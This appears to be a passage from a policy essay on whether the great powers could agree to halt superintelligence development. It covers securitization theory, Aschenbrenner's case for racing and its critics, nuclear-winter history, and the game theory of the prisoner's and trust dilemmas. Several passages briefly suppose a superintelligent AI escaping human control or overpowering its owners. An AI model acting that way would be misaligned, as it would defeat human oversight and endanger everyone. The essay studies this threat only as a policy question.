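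Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde list three conditions that make a claim of existential threat more likely to succeed. The claim should follow a familiar pattern, with a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way out. The speaker should have authority with the audience. The threat should resemble things that people already fear, such as tanks or polluted water. Warnings about superintelligence easily meet the first condition. They do less well on the second, because they have come mainly from scientists and company executives rather than defence ministers. They also do less well on the third, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and nobody can photograph it the way American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba.

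### Humanity as the thing that must survive

Securitization theory originally concentrated on states and similar groups. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, give two reasons for this. Such groups easily come to see one another as threats, and people who speak for something larger, such as humanity, struggle to find an audience. Buzan and Wæver then examine cases above the level of the state, which they call macrosecuritizations.

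A macrosecuritization can make smaller disputes matter less. During the Cold War, France accepted West Germany as an ally in 1955, little more than ten years after German troops had left Paris. But a cause larger than the nation does not always unite rivals. Each Cold War bloc claimed to defend a way of life for the whole world and saw the other as the threat. An anti-AI regime would need a rarer kind of macrosecuritization, which treats the technology itself as a threat to humanity's survival, whoever builds it.

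In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify it as a macrosecuritizing text, meaning one that presents a danger as an existential threat to a group larger than a single state. The statement named the threat and identified humanity as the group at risk, but it proposed no measure that a government could adopt or refuse.

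Humanity also has no human enemy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that states and civilisations hold people's loyalty better than humanity does, partly because each has a clear outsider to define itself against. Humanity has no government either. An American president can order American companies to stop, but nobody holds an equivalent office for the world, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto its attempts to fill that role.

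### Sears on why great powers fail to act

The political scientist Nathan Sears applied these ideas to dangers that could end civilisation or kill everyone. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) argued that policymakers need a framework that puts humankind's survival first, because a national security framework could make such dangers worse. Nations usually protect themselves with arms, deterrence and a favourable balance of power. These may work well against an invading army, but if the danger comes from the weapon itself, each country that arms for its own protection adds to it.

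In his 2023 doctoral thesis, summarised in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears asks why states so often fail to neutralise threats to humankind. He uses the term "macrosecuritization failure" for cases where someone with a reasonable claim to be heard warns of a danger to humanity and proposes a way to avert it, but states do too little. He attributes this failure to rivalry among the great powers. Since no world authority can act for humanity, those powers jointly decide what happens, and within each, a narrative about human survival competes with one about national survival. The powers have room to agree if the narrative about human survival prevails, but otherwise they put their own strength first.

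The thesis names three conditions that influence which story wins:

- **The stability of the distribution of power among states.** A country that fears losing its position has more reason to see restraint as a loss.
- **The power and interests of the domestic groups that try to persuade the government.** Scientists who want joint control may have to compete with armed forces and manufacturers who want the weapon.
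- **What political leaders themselves believe about threats.** The same briefing may alarm one president about a technology and another about the country that is developing it.

Macrosecuritization fails when these conditions leave the great powers more afraid of one another than of the common danger. The first condition looks unfavourable in the case of AI, because China is challenging an American lead. The second and third could change with an election or new advisers.

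Sears did not think failure was inevitable. *Nathan Sears*, a tribute by the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2023), reports that in Sears's thesis the great powers reached agreement on dangers including nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter, but not on others, including climate change, international control of atomic energy and AI. Belfield questions one of the successes, because the Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then cheated on an enormous scale, which suggests that states can agree on a threat and sign a treaty without complying with it.

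Whose consensus a halt needs also depends on which states count as great powers. In a separate paper, Sears defined a great power as a state that can threaten humanity's existence, and judged eight leading states by their capabilities in nuclear war, climate change and AI. Only China, Russia and the United States qualified. By that standard, a halt would not need the agreement of Britain or France, although either could veto a Security Council resolution to enforce it.

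### The dispute over *Situational Awareness*

Two officials can accept the same forecast, that AI will soon be powerful enough to escape human control and overturn the military balance, and still disagree about what to do, because the forecast alone doesn't settle the question. One may conclude that everyone should stop, since AI could escape control whoever builds it, while the other concludes that the country should hurry, since a hostile government may get it first.

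Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, made the best-known case for hurrying to build superintelligence in his essay *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage, even over countries with nuclear deterrents. He therefore considers it a matter of national security and argues that the United States must build it first, through a government-led effort he calls "the Project". He worries most that China or another adversary will steal the weights of an AI system able to automate AI research, just before progress accelerates too much for rivals to catch up.

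His argument is stronger than a simple call to race, and someone who gave no weight to national glory could accept it. He agrees that the technology is dangerous and includes a warning not to "screw it up" among his principles. If two countries are level, neither can delay a risky step without falling behind, whereas a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it for safety work. So he can treat speed now as a way to allow caution later. If China would continue whatever America did, an American pause would remove that lead and leave the decisions about safety to Beijing.

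Critics who draw on Sears reply that Aschenbrenner's essay helps create the race it describes. It mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity. If Washington declares that it must win to survive, Beijing has good reason to conclude the same about itself. The critics also find the reasoning circular. Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause in a few words, then defends the national effort by saying that a pause is not an option. But that effort would deepen the rivalry, which is one of the main obstacles to a pause.

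Their most practical objection is that a government that had built a lead in AI would find it hard to use that lead for safety. To build it, the government would have to convince its officials, army and public that survival depends on supremacy in AI. It would then have to persuade the same people to slow down while a rival was still trying to catch up. The Manhattan Project began from fear of a German atomic bomb, but it continued after Germany's effort had failed.

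The critics also take his military premise further than he does. If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, a country losing the race would have a motive to attack before its rival finished. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention strikes on data centres as one possibility. The prospect of such an attack could push both countries to prevent the technology from being built, even if neither feared losing control of it.

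The charge of circularity is fair, because Aschenbrenner needed to argue at length against a pause and did not. Word counts are weak evidence, since an author who wants to persuade American officials will use their vocabulary. The rivalry would not disappear if Americans described it differently, because Chinese companies have their own reasons for building advanced AI. The choice between the two policies depends on how likely the winner is to keep control of what it builds, and on whether the rival would stop if offered a deal it could check.

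### When national security favours restraint

Sears draws a little too sharp a contrast between nation and humanity. Loss of control would threaten each country as well as the species, so an official who cared only about the nation could still support a halt. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that what a government says it is protecting matters less than how it describes the threat and what it does about it. For example, a government that feared AI-designed pathogens might order its developers to limit what their models can do in biology. It would do this to protect its own citizens, but other countries would be safer too.

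Measures against a rival can also protect against other threats. If Washington made companies guard their model weights against China, the same protections would keep the weights from terrorists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think such national action could be a first step towards joint action, since a government can mobilise its own agencies more easily than it can launch a negotiation. They note that states gave up biological weapons programmes for national reasons before they negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention.

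Framing a rival state as the threat works against a halt. A government can guard model weights whether or not it supports a halt, but an agreement to stop AI development requires each government to fear the technology itself.

### Does accepting a threat change policy?

Securitization theory is hard to test because its central claim can become true by definition. If a scholar treats a government's exceptional measures as evidence that it accepted a threat as existential, acceptance will always seem to explain the measures. A proper test would measure acceptance separately and then check whether exceptional measures followed.

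Official language is one possible measure of whether a state treats a danger as existential, but it may reflect the institution that produced it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. Military themes made up 10.67 per cent of the coded passages in a 2019 report by a national security commission and 1.60 per cent in a 2023 executive order. Regulatory themes made up 3.34 per cent in the report and 20.32 per cent in the order. A security commission will tend to discuss adversaries, whatever its members believe about AI. The study covers too few texts, all of them American, to show whether the language altered any decision.

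People can also accept that a danger is real and do very little about it. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, a 2026 article that builds on Sears, examines this for nuclear weapons. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, the author's summary, reports surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. They saw it as a problem for the distant future or one they could do nothing about.

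Politicians with short terms have a similar incentive. With an invented risk of 2 per cent a year, the chance of disaster is

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 10 per cent over a five-year term

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64 per cent over fifty years.

Each successive leader could reasonably expect to leave office before anything happened. According to the summary, AI might follow this pattern if every new model brought large profits and only a small added risk. The summary also describes a timing problem, in which people disagree about whether a new technology threatens survival until armies and industries already depend on it.

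Other scholars doubt that rivalry explains as much as Sears thought. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) finds existing explanations unconvincing and looks instead at how people think about time, since a warning of extinction requires them to imagine that humanity's future may end. It also argues that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has succeeded, although Sears counted non-proliferation as a success. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) argues that nuclear powers resist disarmament partly because of ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of identity. A government that saw leadership in AI as part of its national identity might resist a halt for the same reason.

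Some evidence suggests that describing a danger in the language of security does not help to reduce it. *Is Securitisation a Natural and Useful Response to Existential Threats?* compares the wording of American presidential papers with American success in reducing organised violence, and finds no correlation to suggest that such language is useful. This is a reason not to assume that alarm produces results. But presidents may use such language most in the hardest conflicts, which would make it look ineffective even if it helped. Wars also differ from a technology that governments could decline to build.

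Acceptance probably matters more for some designs than for others. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that governments can require developers to report large training runs through normal politics, as they do with drugs and aircraft. They think that a system to register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability level would probably need securitization first. A halt demands even more, so acceptance looks close to necessary for one, but the nuclear surveys suggest that leaders would also have to believe that the danger is near and that they are able to remedy it.

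### Who would speak for humanity

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, argue that successful macrosecuritization could extend the power of the strongest states in the name of protecting everyone. People have often used the neutral-sounding word "humanity", like "civilisation", to exclude those they called savages. The word also hides that some countries create far more of the danger than others.

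Hobson and Corry also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which concerns conditions that might make some future harm possible. An emergency over a threat can end when the threat does, but there are always more risks, so emergency powers against them could spread and become permanent. Within a state, the sovereign decides what counts as an emergency. In a world of unequal states, Hobson and Corry expect a global security elite to decide, and to present its own interests as those of humanity.

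This objection applies to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which the United States and China would govern. The French or Russian government might well conclude that "humanity" meant the United States and China, and refuse to join for that reason. The objection therefore bears on whether the powers would adopt a regime, as well as whether it would be just.

Sears accepted part of this criticism. Belfield quotes him as admitting that his work was guilty of "papering-over difference" and as calling for a truly global discussion. Another reply, *When is securitization morally required?*, sets conditions on the use of emergency powers. It argues that a duty to securitize arises only when plausible and less harmful alternatives have been tried and failed. For AI, this test would require governments to try lighter rules before a halt. Supporters of a halt could object that the test assumes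 a second chance, which nobody would have if the first failure were a permanent loss of control. They could add that a race also concentrates power, with no treaty to limit the winner.

### Emergency powers or ordinary risk management

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would prefer governments to manage AI as a risk rather than declare it a threat. Threat language identifies an adversary, creates urgency and justifies secrecy. It can also help the cause its users oppose. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of advanced AI. Under risk management, officials set safety margins, monitor developers and revise the rules as they learn. This approach requires no enemy, and rival governments can adopt common standards without first becoming friends. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells hope that AI could eventually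 become a matter of normal politics.

They admit that this approach has drawbacks, since constant talk of risk can make insecurity feel permanent and encourage people to monitor themselves. They argue that it produces steadier cooperation, but they did not test this. They studied what people said about AI and did not compare how long agreements of each kind lasted.

Supporters of a halt also reply that ordinary risk management, which weighs harm against benefit, relies on learning from accidents. Investigators can study one plane crash and prevent the next, but the same approach suits superintelligence only if early failures are small enough to survive. Supporters add that ordinary risk management gives every affected industry a say in the rules, so companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake would argue for a higher limit at each review.

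The two approaches could work at different stages. Leaders might need a sense of emergency to close part of an industry, while inspectors would need routine procedures and steady budgets to keep it closed after the alarm faded. An enforced halt would have to begin with that sense of emergency, but a slowdown like Plan A could rely much more on routine from the start, because companies would keep training and selling models below the ceiling.

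## Shared threat perception: what has to be shared, and whether it is enough

A government that saw superintelligence as a threat to its survival could stop its own companies from building it, but would hesitate to do so alone. Supporters of an anti-AI regime therefore often hope for shared threat perception, in which rival governments see the same danger and know that the others see it too. They argue that if Washington and Beijing both feared the technology, the two governments would put their rivalry aside and agree to stop.

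### The parts of a shared threat

Two governments can agree that AI is dangerous while fearing different things. An American official may fear a system that escapes human control, while a Chinese official may fear chatbots that spread dissent. Both could sign a declaration on the risks of AI, but the Chinese official would want tighter rules on content and would see no reason to stop anyone from training larger models.

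Governments also have to agree on where the danger comes from. In the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union both feared nuclear war, and each blamed the other. Soviet publicity abroad named American actions as the main cause of the arms race, according to the CIA's declassified assessment *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984). In *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985), the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told Congress that the Soviet Union had quadrupled its weapons since 1972. A government that blames its rival will try to outbuild it or hold it back, and will see no reason to stop its own work.

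Different views of severity and timing can divide governments that agree on everything else. A country that expects a disaster to hurt its rival more has less reason to help prevent it. Timing matters because a halt costs money from the first day. If one government expects superintelligence in three years and the other in thirty, the second will still question the need to stop now, even if both describe the danger in the same way.

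Finally, each government has to know that the other shares its fear. In the summer of 1939, Britain, France and the Soviet Union all saw Nazi Germany as a danger and discussed an alliance. The talks failed partly because each side suspected the other of wanting it to fight Germany alone, and in August Stalin made a pact with Hitler instead.

Game theorists call a fact common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An old puzzle shows why this is hard to achieve. Two generals are camped on opposite hills and can win only if they attack together. One sends a messenger, who may not get through, to propose attacking at dawn, but he won't attack unless he knows the message arrived. The other sends back a confirmation, and then needs to know that it arrived. However many messengers they send, the generals can't both be certain that the other will attack.

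Governments can act on less than certainty, but they face a version of the same problem. If an American president learns from spies that China's leader is privately terrified of superintelligence, but the Chinese leader doesn't know that the president knows, he still expects America to race and so keeps racing too. A public declaration works better than a secret report because each leader can see that the other has heard it. At Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The leaders of the UN Security Council's five permanent members repeated the statement in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and within days Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on alert. The 2022 statement made it common knowledge that all five considered nuclear war a disaster, but it did not commit any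 of them to a way of avoiding it.

### Aliens and asteroids

During the Geneva summit, Reagan and Gorbachev went for a walk with only their interpreters. Gorbachev revealed in 2009 that Reagan had asked him whether they could set aside their differences if aliens invaded, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Reagan and Gorbachev Agreed to Pause the Cold War*. Reagan had already told the story in remarks of 4 December 1985, which the Reagan Foundation (1985) reproduces, saying that a threat from another planet would make the two countries forget their "little local differences". History News Network's *Ronald Reagan and the Day the Earth Stood Still* traces the idea to a science-fiction film and notes that some of Reagan's advisers disapproved of it.

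The invasion might not unite the superpowers, even though it seems to have every element of a shared threat. Everyone can see the ships, and neither superpower can blame the other for sending them. But an invader who can bargain can offer one side better terms. After Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, the Tlaxcalans first fought him and then joined him against their old enemies, the Aztecs.

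An asteroid can't bargain, so it is a simpler example, though countries' interests could still diverge. A mission that only partly deflected the asteroid would move the point of impact from one country to another. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone able to deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it. Still, nobody gains from an impact, and one successful mission is enough. If the United States deflected the asteroid, Russia would be safe without doing anything. With AI, everyone able to build superintelligence has to refrain from building it, and a single exception could defeat the purpose of the others' restraint.

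The larger difference is that superintelligence is both the prize and the danger. The asteroid would be more like AI if it were made of a priceless metal and the first country to land on it could steer it into a safe orbit and keep it. If that country's engineers made a mistake, the asteroid would hit the Earth. Every government would agree on its size and speed and on the effects of an impact. They might still race to reach it, because each trusted its own engineers or feared that another country would go first.

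How much this weakens Reagan's analogy depends on the odds of steering the asteroid safely. If every government believed that nobody could do it, none would be tempted by the metal, and the asteroid would again be purely a threat. So people who think that nobody could control superintelligence can still use the analogy, but only with listeners who agree with them. Even then, the weaker systems built on the way to superintelligence would be useful, so a country that stopped early would give up benefits that a country stopping slightly later would keep.

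Reagan later extended the comparison to war, asking the United Nations in 1987 whether an alien force was already among us. Nuclear weapons are a better guide to AI than aliens are because, like AI, they have owners who expect to gain an advantage from them.

### How rivals misread each other

The steps a country takes to protect itself often look like a threat to its neighbour. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Central Europe during the Cold War was an example. NATO and the Warsaw Pact each kept more than 20,000 tanks along the border between the two Germanies. In his memoir *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, von Hippel (2013), an American physicist who worked with Soviet colleagues on arms control, writes that both forces had a defensive purpose. But each side feared that the other's tanks might break through, and between them they deployed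 thousands of battlefield nuclear weapons.

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in 1978 that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The dilemma is worst when attacking first brings an advantage and observers can't tell the difference. AI comes close to this case. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair or exploit them, and the data centre looks the same from outside. If governments also believe that the first to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage, they have little time to find out what a rival intends.

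Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory, set out in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), holds that states respond not only to another state's power but also to how near it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive it seems. This is why Western Europe allied itself with the United States after 1945, although the United States was the stronger superpower. By the same reasoning, the United States would worry far more about a powerful model in China than about an identical one in Britain. That makes sense if the danger is that an enemy will use the model as a weapon. But if the danger is loss of control, the model is equally dangerous in either country, and a government that judges threats by their owners will overlook the models its allies own.

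Rivals may also mistake a sincere warning for a trick. In July 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and offered to extend the moratorium indefinitely if the United States joined it. As von Hippel recounts, Reagan's spokesmen replied that the Soviet Union had stopped only after deploying a new generation of warheads, while the United States still had new ones to test. They also said nobody could verify a moratorium, although a seismic array in Norway had detected a half-kiloton chemical explosion at the main Soviet test site during an earthquake elsewhere.

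Any government that proposed a halt to AI would be suspected of seeking an advantage over its rivals. Chinese officials could say that a US proposal was meant to freeze the American lead, and American officials could say that a Chinese proposal was meant to give China time to catch up. Either accusation would be plausible even if the proposal were honest, because a dishonest government might use the same words.

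A state that proposes an arms limit can help show it is sincere by doing something a deceiver would avoid. In July 1986 Gorbachev let an American environmental group set up seismic stations at the Soviet nuclear test site, over the objections of many members of his Politburo. This changed minds in the House of Representatives, which called for a joint moratorium with on-site inspections, but the Reagan administration refused and the United States went on testing until September 1992. Inspection could also correct alarming guesses. In 1985 the Pentagon published an artist's picture of a supposed Soviet laser weapon at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. When Americans visited in 1989, they found a 20-kilowatt laser and some much weaker ones, while the United States was testing a laser of about 1,000 kilowatts.

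### Experts on both sides

Scientists often trust one another's measurements even when their governments do not. In the Pulitzer Center's *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War*, Michael MacCracken, a climate scientist at an American weapons laboratory, recalled frequent exchanges with Soviet colleagues in the early 1980s, when relations between the two governments were hostile. Such contacts can help rival governments recognize the same threat without their leaders having to persuade each other.

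*Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, calls a group that can do this an epistemic community, meaning a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field that matters for policy. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. They gain influence because officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem may not know where their country's interests lie, and so ask experts to explain the likely consequences of each choice. Some of the experts then take posts in government, where their way of seeing the problem becomes routine. If members of one community advise two rival governments, the governments may both come to define their interests in compatible ways.

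Missile defence is the best-documented case. In the late 1960s American physicists told senior Soviet physicists that an attacker could defeat defences against nuclear missiles with simple countermeasures, and that each side would build more missiles to overcome the other's defences. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists went to Moscow five times to argue this. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited such defences. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the idea to a group of American strategists and scientists whose views the American government adopted as the basis for negotiation. The group contained several factions, united mostly by their opposition to common rivals, so such a group may not need to agree on everything.

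The contacts between Soviet and American scientists outlasted the treaty. After Reagan announced his plan for a missile shield in 1983, a puzzled group of Soviet scientists wrote to ask whether their American colleagues had changed their minds about missile defence, which they had not. One of the Soviet scientists, Evgeny Velikhov, was close to Gorbachev, whose government phased out most of its own missile-defence programmes over the next few years.

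Experts have this influence only where political conditions allow it. Haas accepts that the effect of their advice depends on the distribution of power among states, and cites a study of post-war economic planning in which experts prevailed only on matters outside the main political fight. The thesis *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* reports that a network of scientists and strategists supported American-Russian nuclear security programmes in the 1990s, and that many of these programmes later faltered.

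Experts can also appear to agree without having checked each other's findings independently. Many people took Soviet studies of the climate after a nuclear war as independent confirmation of American ones. The CIA concluded that the Soviet work relied almost entirely on American ideas, data and models. The leading Soviet researcher, Vladimir Aleksandrov, had run simulations on an American supercomputer. A few Western scientists disputed the CIA's conclusion, but officials in both countries had some reason to give the agreement less weight.

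AI researchers already have much of what Haas says defines an epistemic community. They read the same papers and can test many of one another's results. But as a profession they lack a shared belief about causes, because they disagree on whether engineers could keep control of superintelligence. Those who favour a prohibition might form their own epistemic community, but governments would still have to choose between its advice and the advice of equally qualified researchers who think a halt is unnecessary.

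### Restraint without a common fear

States can restrain themselves without a shared fear of extinction. The argument against missile defence rested on self-interest, since a system that an enemy could cheaply defeat would waste money and provoke the enemy into building a larger arsenal. Gorbachev's scientific advisers made the same argument against copying Reagan's shield, and he could act on it without waiting for Washington. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to stop their ships and aircraft from harassing one another, because commanders wanted to avoid collisions.

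The missile case is an imperfect test because fear of nuclear war was always present. The naval agreement is a better one, and it shows that some kinds of restraint don't require a shared fear of extinction. Governments can even sign the same agreement for different reasons. China might accept a halt because it expected to lose the race, while the United States might accept one because it feared losing control of the winning AI.

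These precedents required governments to give up far less than an anti-AI regime would. The ABM Treaty restricted a technology that many experts thought would not work, and the naval agreement required captains to keep their distance. Superintelligence might work extremely well, at least at first. Self-interest could support a halt only if each government expected continued development to leave it worse off. A government that now expects to win would probably need some serious fear to reach that conclusion.

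### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 Sagan and four colleagues published a study of how a nuclear war would affect the climate. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, smoke and dust blocked most sunlight over the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere for more than a week, and inland temperatures stayed below freezing for about three months. They found that even 100 megatons, dropped on cities, could have large effects. This "nuclear winter" seemed to make a successful first strike suicidal, because the attacker's people might starve even if it destroyed every enemy missile and lost no cities to retaliation.

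The warning reached both governments. Velikhov told an American contact that he had personally briefed the Soviet foreign minister, defence minister and former chief of the general staff. In February 1985 Reagan cited "a great many reputable scientists" who thought a nuclear war would end in victory for no one, as footage in a Retro Report documentary shows. *Some policy implications of nuclear winter* (Gertler, 1985), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military, stressed the importance of getting both superpowers to take the danger seriously and include it in their planning.

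Neither side disarmed. Each was waiting for evidence that the other had changed course. The CIA had expected that this research alone would not change Soviet nuclear policy, because the evidence was not yet convincing and Soviet leaders could see no response to it in American weapons programmes. Three months later, Weinberger argued that dramatic American cuts would raise the risk of attack unless the Soviet Union took similar steps.

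They also suspected each other's motives. Weinberger wrote that differences between Soviet and American perceptions of the danger would be particularly important, then concluded that Moscow treated the subject as an opportunity for propaganda. He had some evidence for this, since Soviet scientists admitted errors in private while telling the public that the effects were certain. One Soviet model used about 700 million tons of smoke, when the American study had estimated between 100 and 300 million. It predicted that temperatures over the United States would fall by about 40°C, while comparable Western models predicted around 10°C.

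Officials treated nuclear winter as a reason for policies they already favoured. Weinberger said that it strengthened the case for deterrence and made it more urgent to have new weapons that would be more accurate and start fewer fires. He also presented Reagan's missile shield as a way to remove the threat altogether. The CIA thought that Soviet leaders, if convinced, might turn to smaller warheads and larger food stores, or put more effort into conventional and biological weapons. It also expected them to demand exceptionally strong proof, because the theory conflicted with a strategy of massive early strikes.

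The theory of nuclear winter may still have helped bring about arms cuts. Von Hippel told Retro Report that Gorbachev had testified that it increased his concern about nuclear war. The abstract of *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* (2014) argues that the theory influenced the American debate and resonated in the Soviet Union, though historians have largely dismissed it as a political movement. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all 2,611 of their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and a 1991 treaty was meant to cut deployed strategic warheads by about half. But Gorbachev had other reasons to want cuts, including a failing economy, and both countries kept thousands of warheads.

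The superpowers arguably never really shared a fear of nuclear winter, which is a fair objection to using it alone as evidence that shared threat perception is not enough. Scientists disputed the forecasts, and later work softened them to what the journalist Andrew Revkin, speaking to The World (2016), called "nuclear autumn". Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) describes a fierce debate that largely died down after the 1980s. But both superpowers already accepted that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, with or without a change in the climate, and they still kept their arsenals.

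The nuclear powers kept their weapons mostly because they believed that the weapons prevented nuclear war. *Reclaiming nuclear politics?* (van Munster and Sylvest, 2014) uses the term "nuclear realists" for John Herz, Bertrand Russell and other thinkers of the 1950s who saw the same danger but held that humanity could avoid collective suicide only by looking beyond national security. Governments preferred deterrence. So two rivals can share a fear, and even know that they share it, without agreeing that giving up the weapon would make them safer.

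On this point, the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is more favourable to a halt. A nuclear arsenal causes its worst harm only if someone uses it, so its owner can claim that possession keeps the peace. If nobody can control superintelligence, building it would itself be the disaster, and nobody could keep one safely in reserve to deter others. A government that accepted this could not use deterrence to justify building one, though a government that trusted its own engineers to keep control still could.

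A weaker claim passes both tests. Shared fear makes rivals more likely to accept restraints that require significant sacrifice when they fear the technology more than they fear whoever has it, believe that stopping would reduce the danger, and expect each other to stop. Restraints that require less sacrifice may not need a shared fear. For a halt to AI, governments could have different fears, but each would have to see stopping as a national interest. Lewis-Jones considers this essential to any policy that puts humanity's survival first.

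## When restraint would serve a rival's own interest

Fear of superintelligence would lead to a halt only if each power also expected to gain by stopping. The usual objection is that no power would expect to, because each does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If China stops, the United States can build superintelligence first, and if China carries on, stopping would let China build it first. Chinese officials can reason in the same way, so both governments might race even though each fears the technology and knows the other does too.

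Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is a good way to test this objection. We can use it to identify which beliefs the objection depends on and how far they would have to change before it no longer held, though not to predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

### The case for racing

The best-known version of this objection is Aschenbrenner's call for the United States to build superintelligence first. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued similarly against the *Statement on Superintelligence*, warning that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). As evidence, he noted that Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba,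 had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

The argument remains common in Washington. Pethokoukis (2026) repeated it in May, in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, as the White House prepared an order on AI safety. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. ITIF, a technology think tank, objected in a press release, *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026), that the ban would help China and leave the underlying risks in place.

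These warnings are about one country stopping alone, whereas an anti-AI regime would stop both. They count against a regime only if each side would break a joint promise. AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* argues that they would, citing Soviet cheating on the biological weapons ban.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that matches the best humans at every mental task. They write that supporters of racing must believe that AGI is achievable soon, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who owns it, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. Many supporters also think that researchers can only learn to control advanced AI by studying it, so slowing down would delay safety too.

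### Two kinds of dilemma

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, describes the racers as wanting to stop but believing they can't. That would make the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. Katzke and Futerman think it is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and defects only out of fear that the other will.

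The table gives example payoffs to one country. The prisoner's dilemma figures come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's account of the racing view, and the trust dilemma figures from Katzke and Futerman. The two scales are unrelated, so payoffs can be meaningfully compared only within a column.

| This country | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 10 |
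| Races | Holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. A treaty that left those payoffs unchanged would not change either country's behaviour. In the trust dilemma, a country whose rival holds back gets 10 if it also holds back, but only 2 if it races. Racing is still better if the rival races. The trust dilemma therefore has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and a mutual race, which are stable because neither country can do better by changing course alone.

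The trust dilemma doesn't require much trust if restraint is valuable enough. Suppose a government thinks that its rival will hold back with probability q. With the payoffs in the table, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). The government should hold back if

10q > 1 + q, so q > 1/9.

An 11 per cent chance that the rival will hold back would be enough for the government to do the same. Katzke and Futerman therefore say that checks on compliance don't need to be close to perfect. But the figure depends on the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint, which they chose for illustration. If that payoff were 3, the government would need to think its rival more likely than not to hold back.

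### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman defend their high value for restraint using two beliefs the racers themselves hold: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states put their survival first. They argue that if both are true, a race endangers all the countries in it, even the winner. They call this the Manhattan Trap in their title, after the Manhattan Project.

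China might attack an American project before it was finished, a danger that Aschenbrenner's critics also raise. The United States could avoid this risk only if China failed to understand what was at stake, the project stayed secret, or China thought it could win the race itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

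The winner could also lose control of its own AI. A system able to overpower China's armed forces could overpower America's too. Superintelligence would give one country a decisive lead only if progress were too fast for its rivals to keep up, and that speed would leave engineers little time to notice and correct mistakes. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman think American democracy would probably not survive this.

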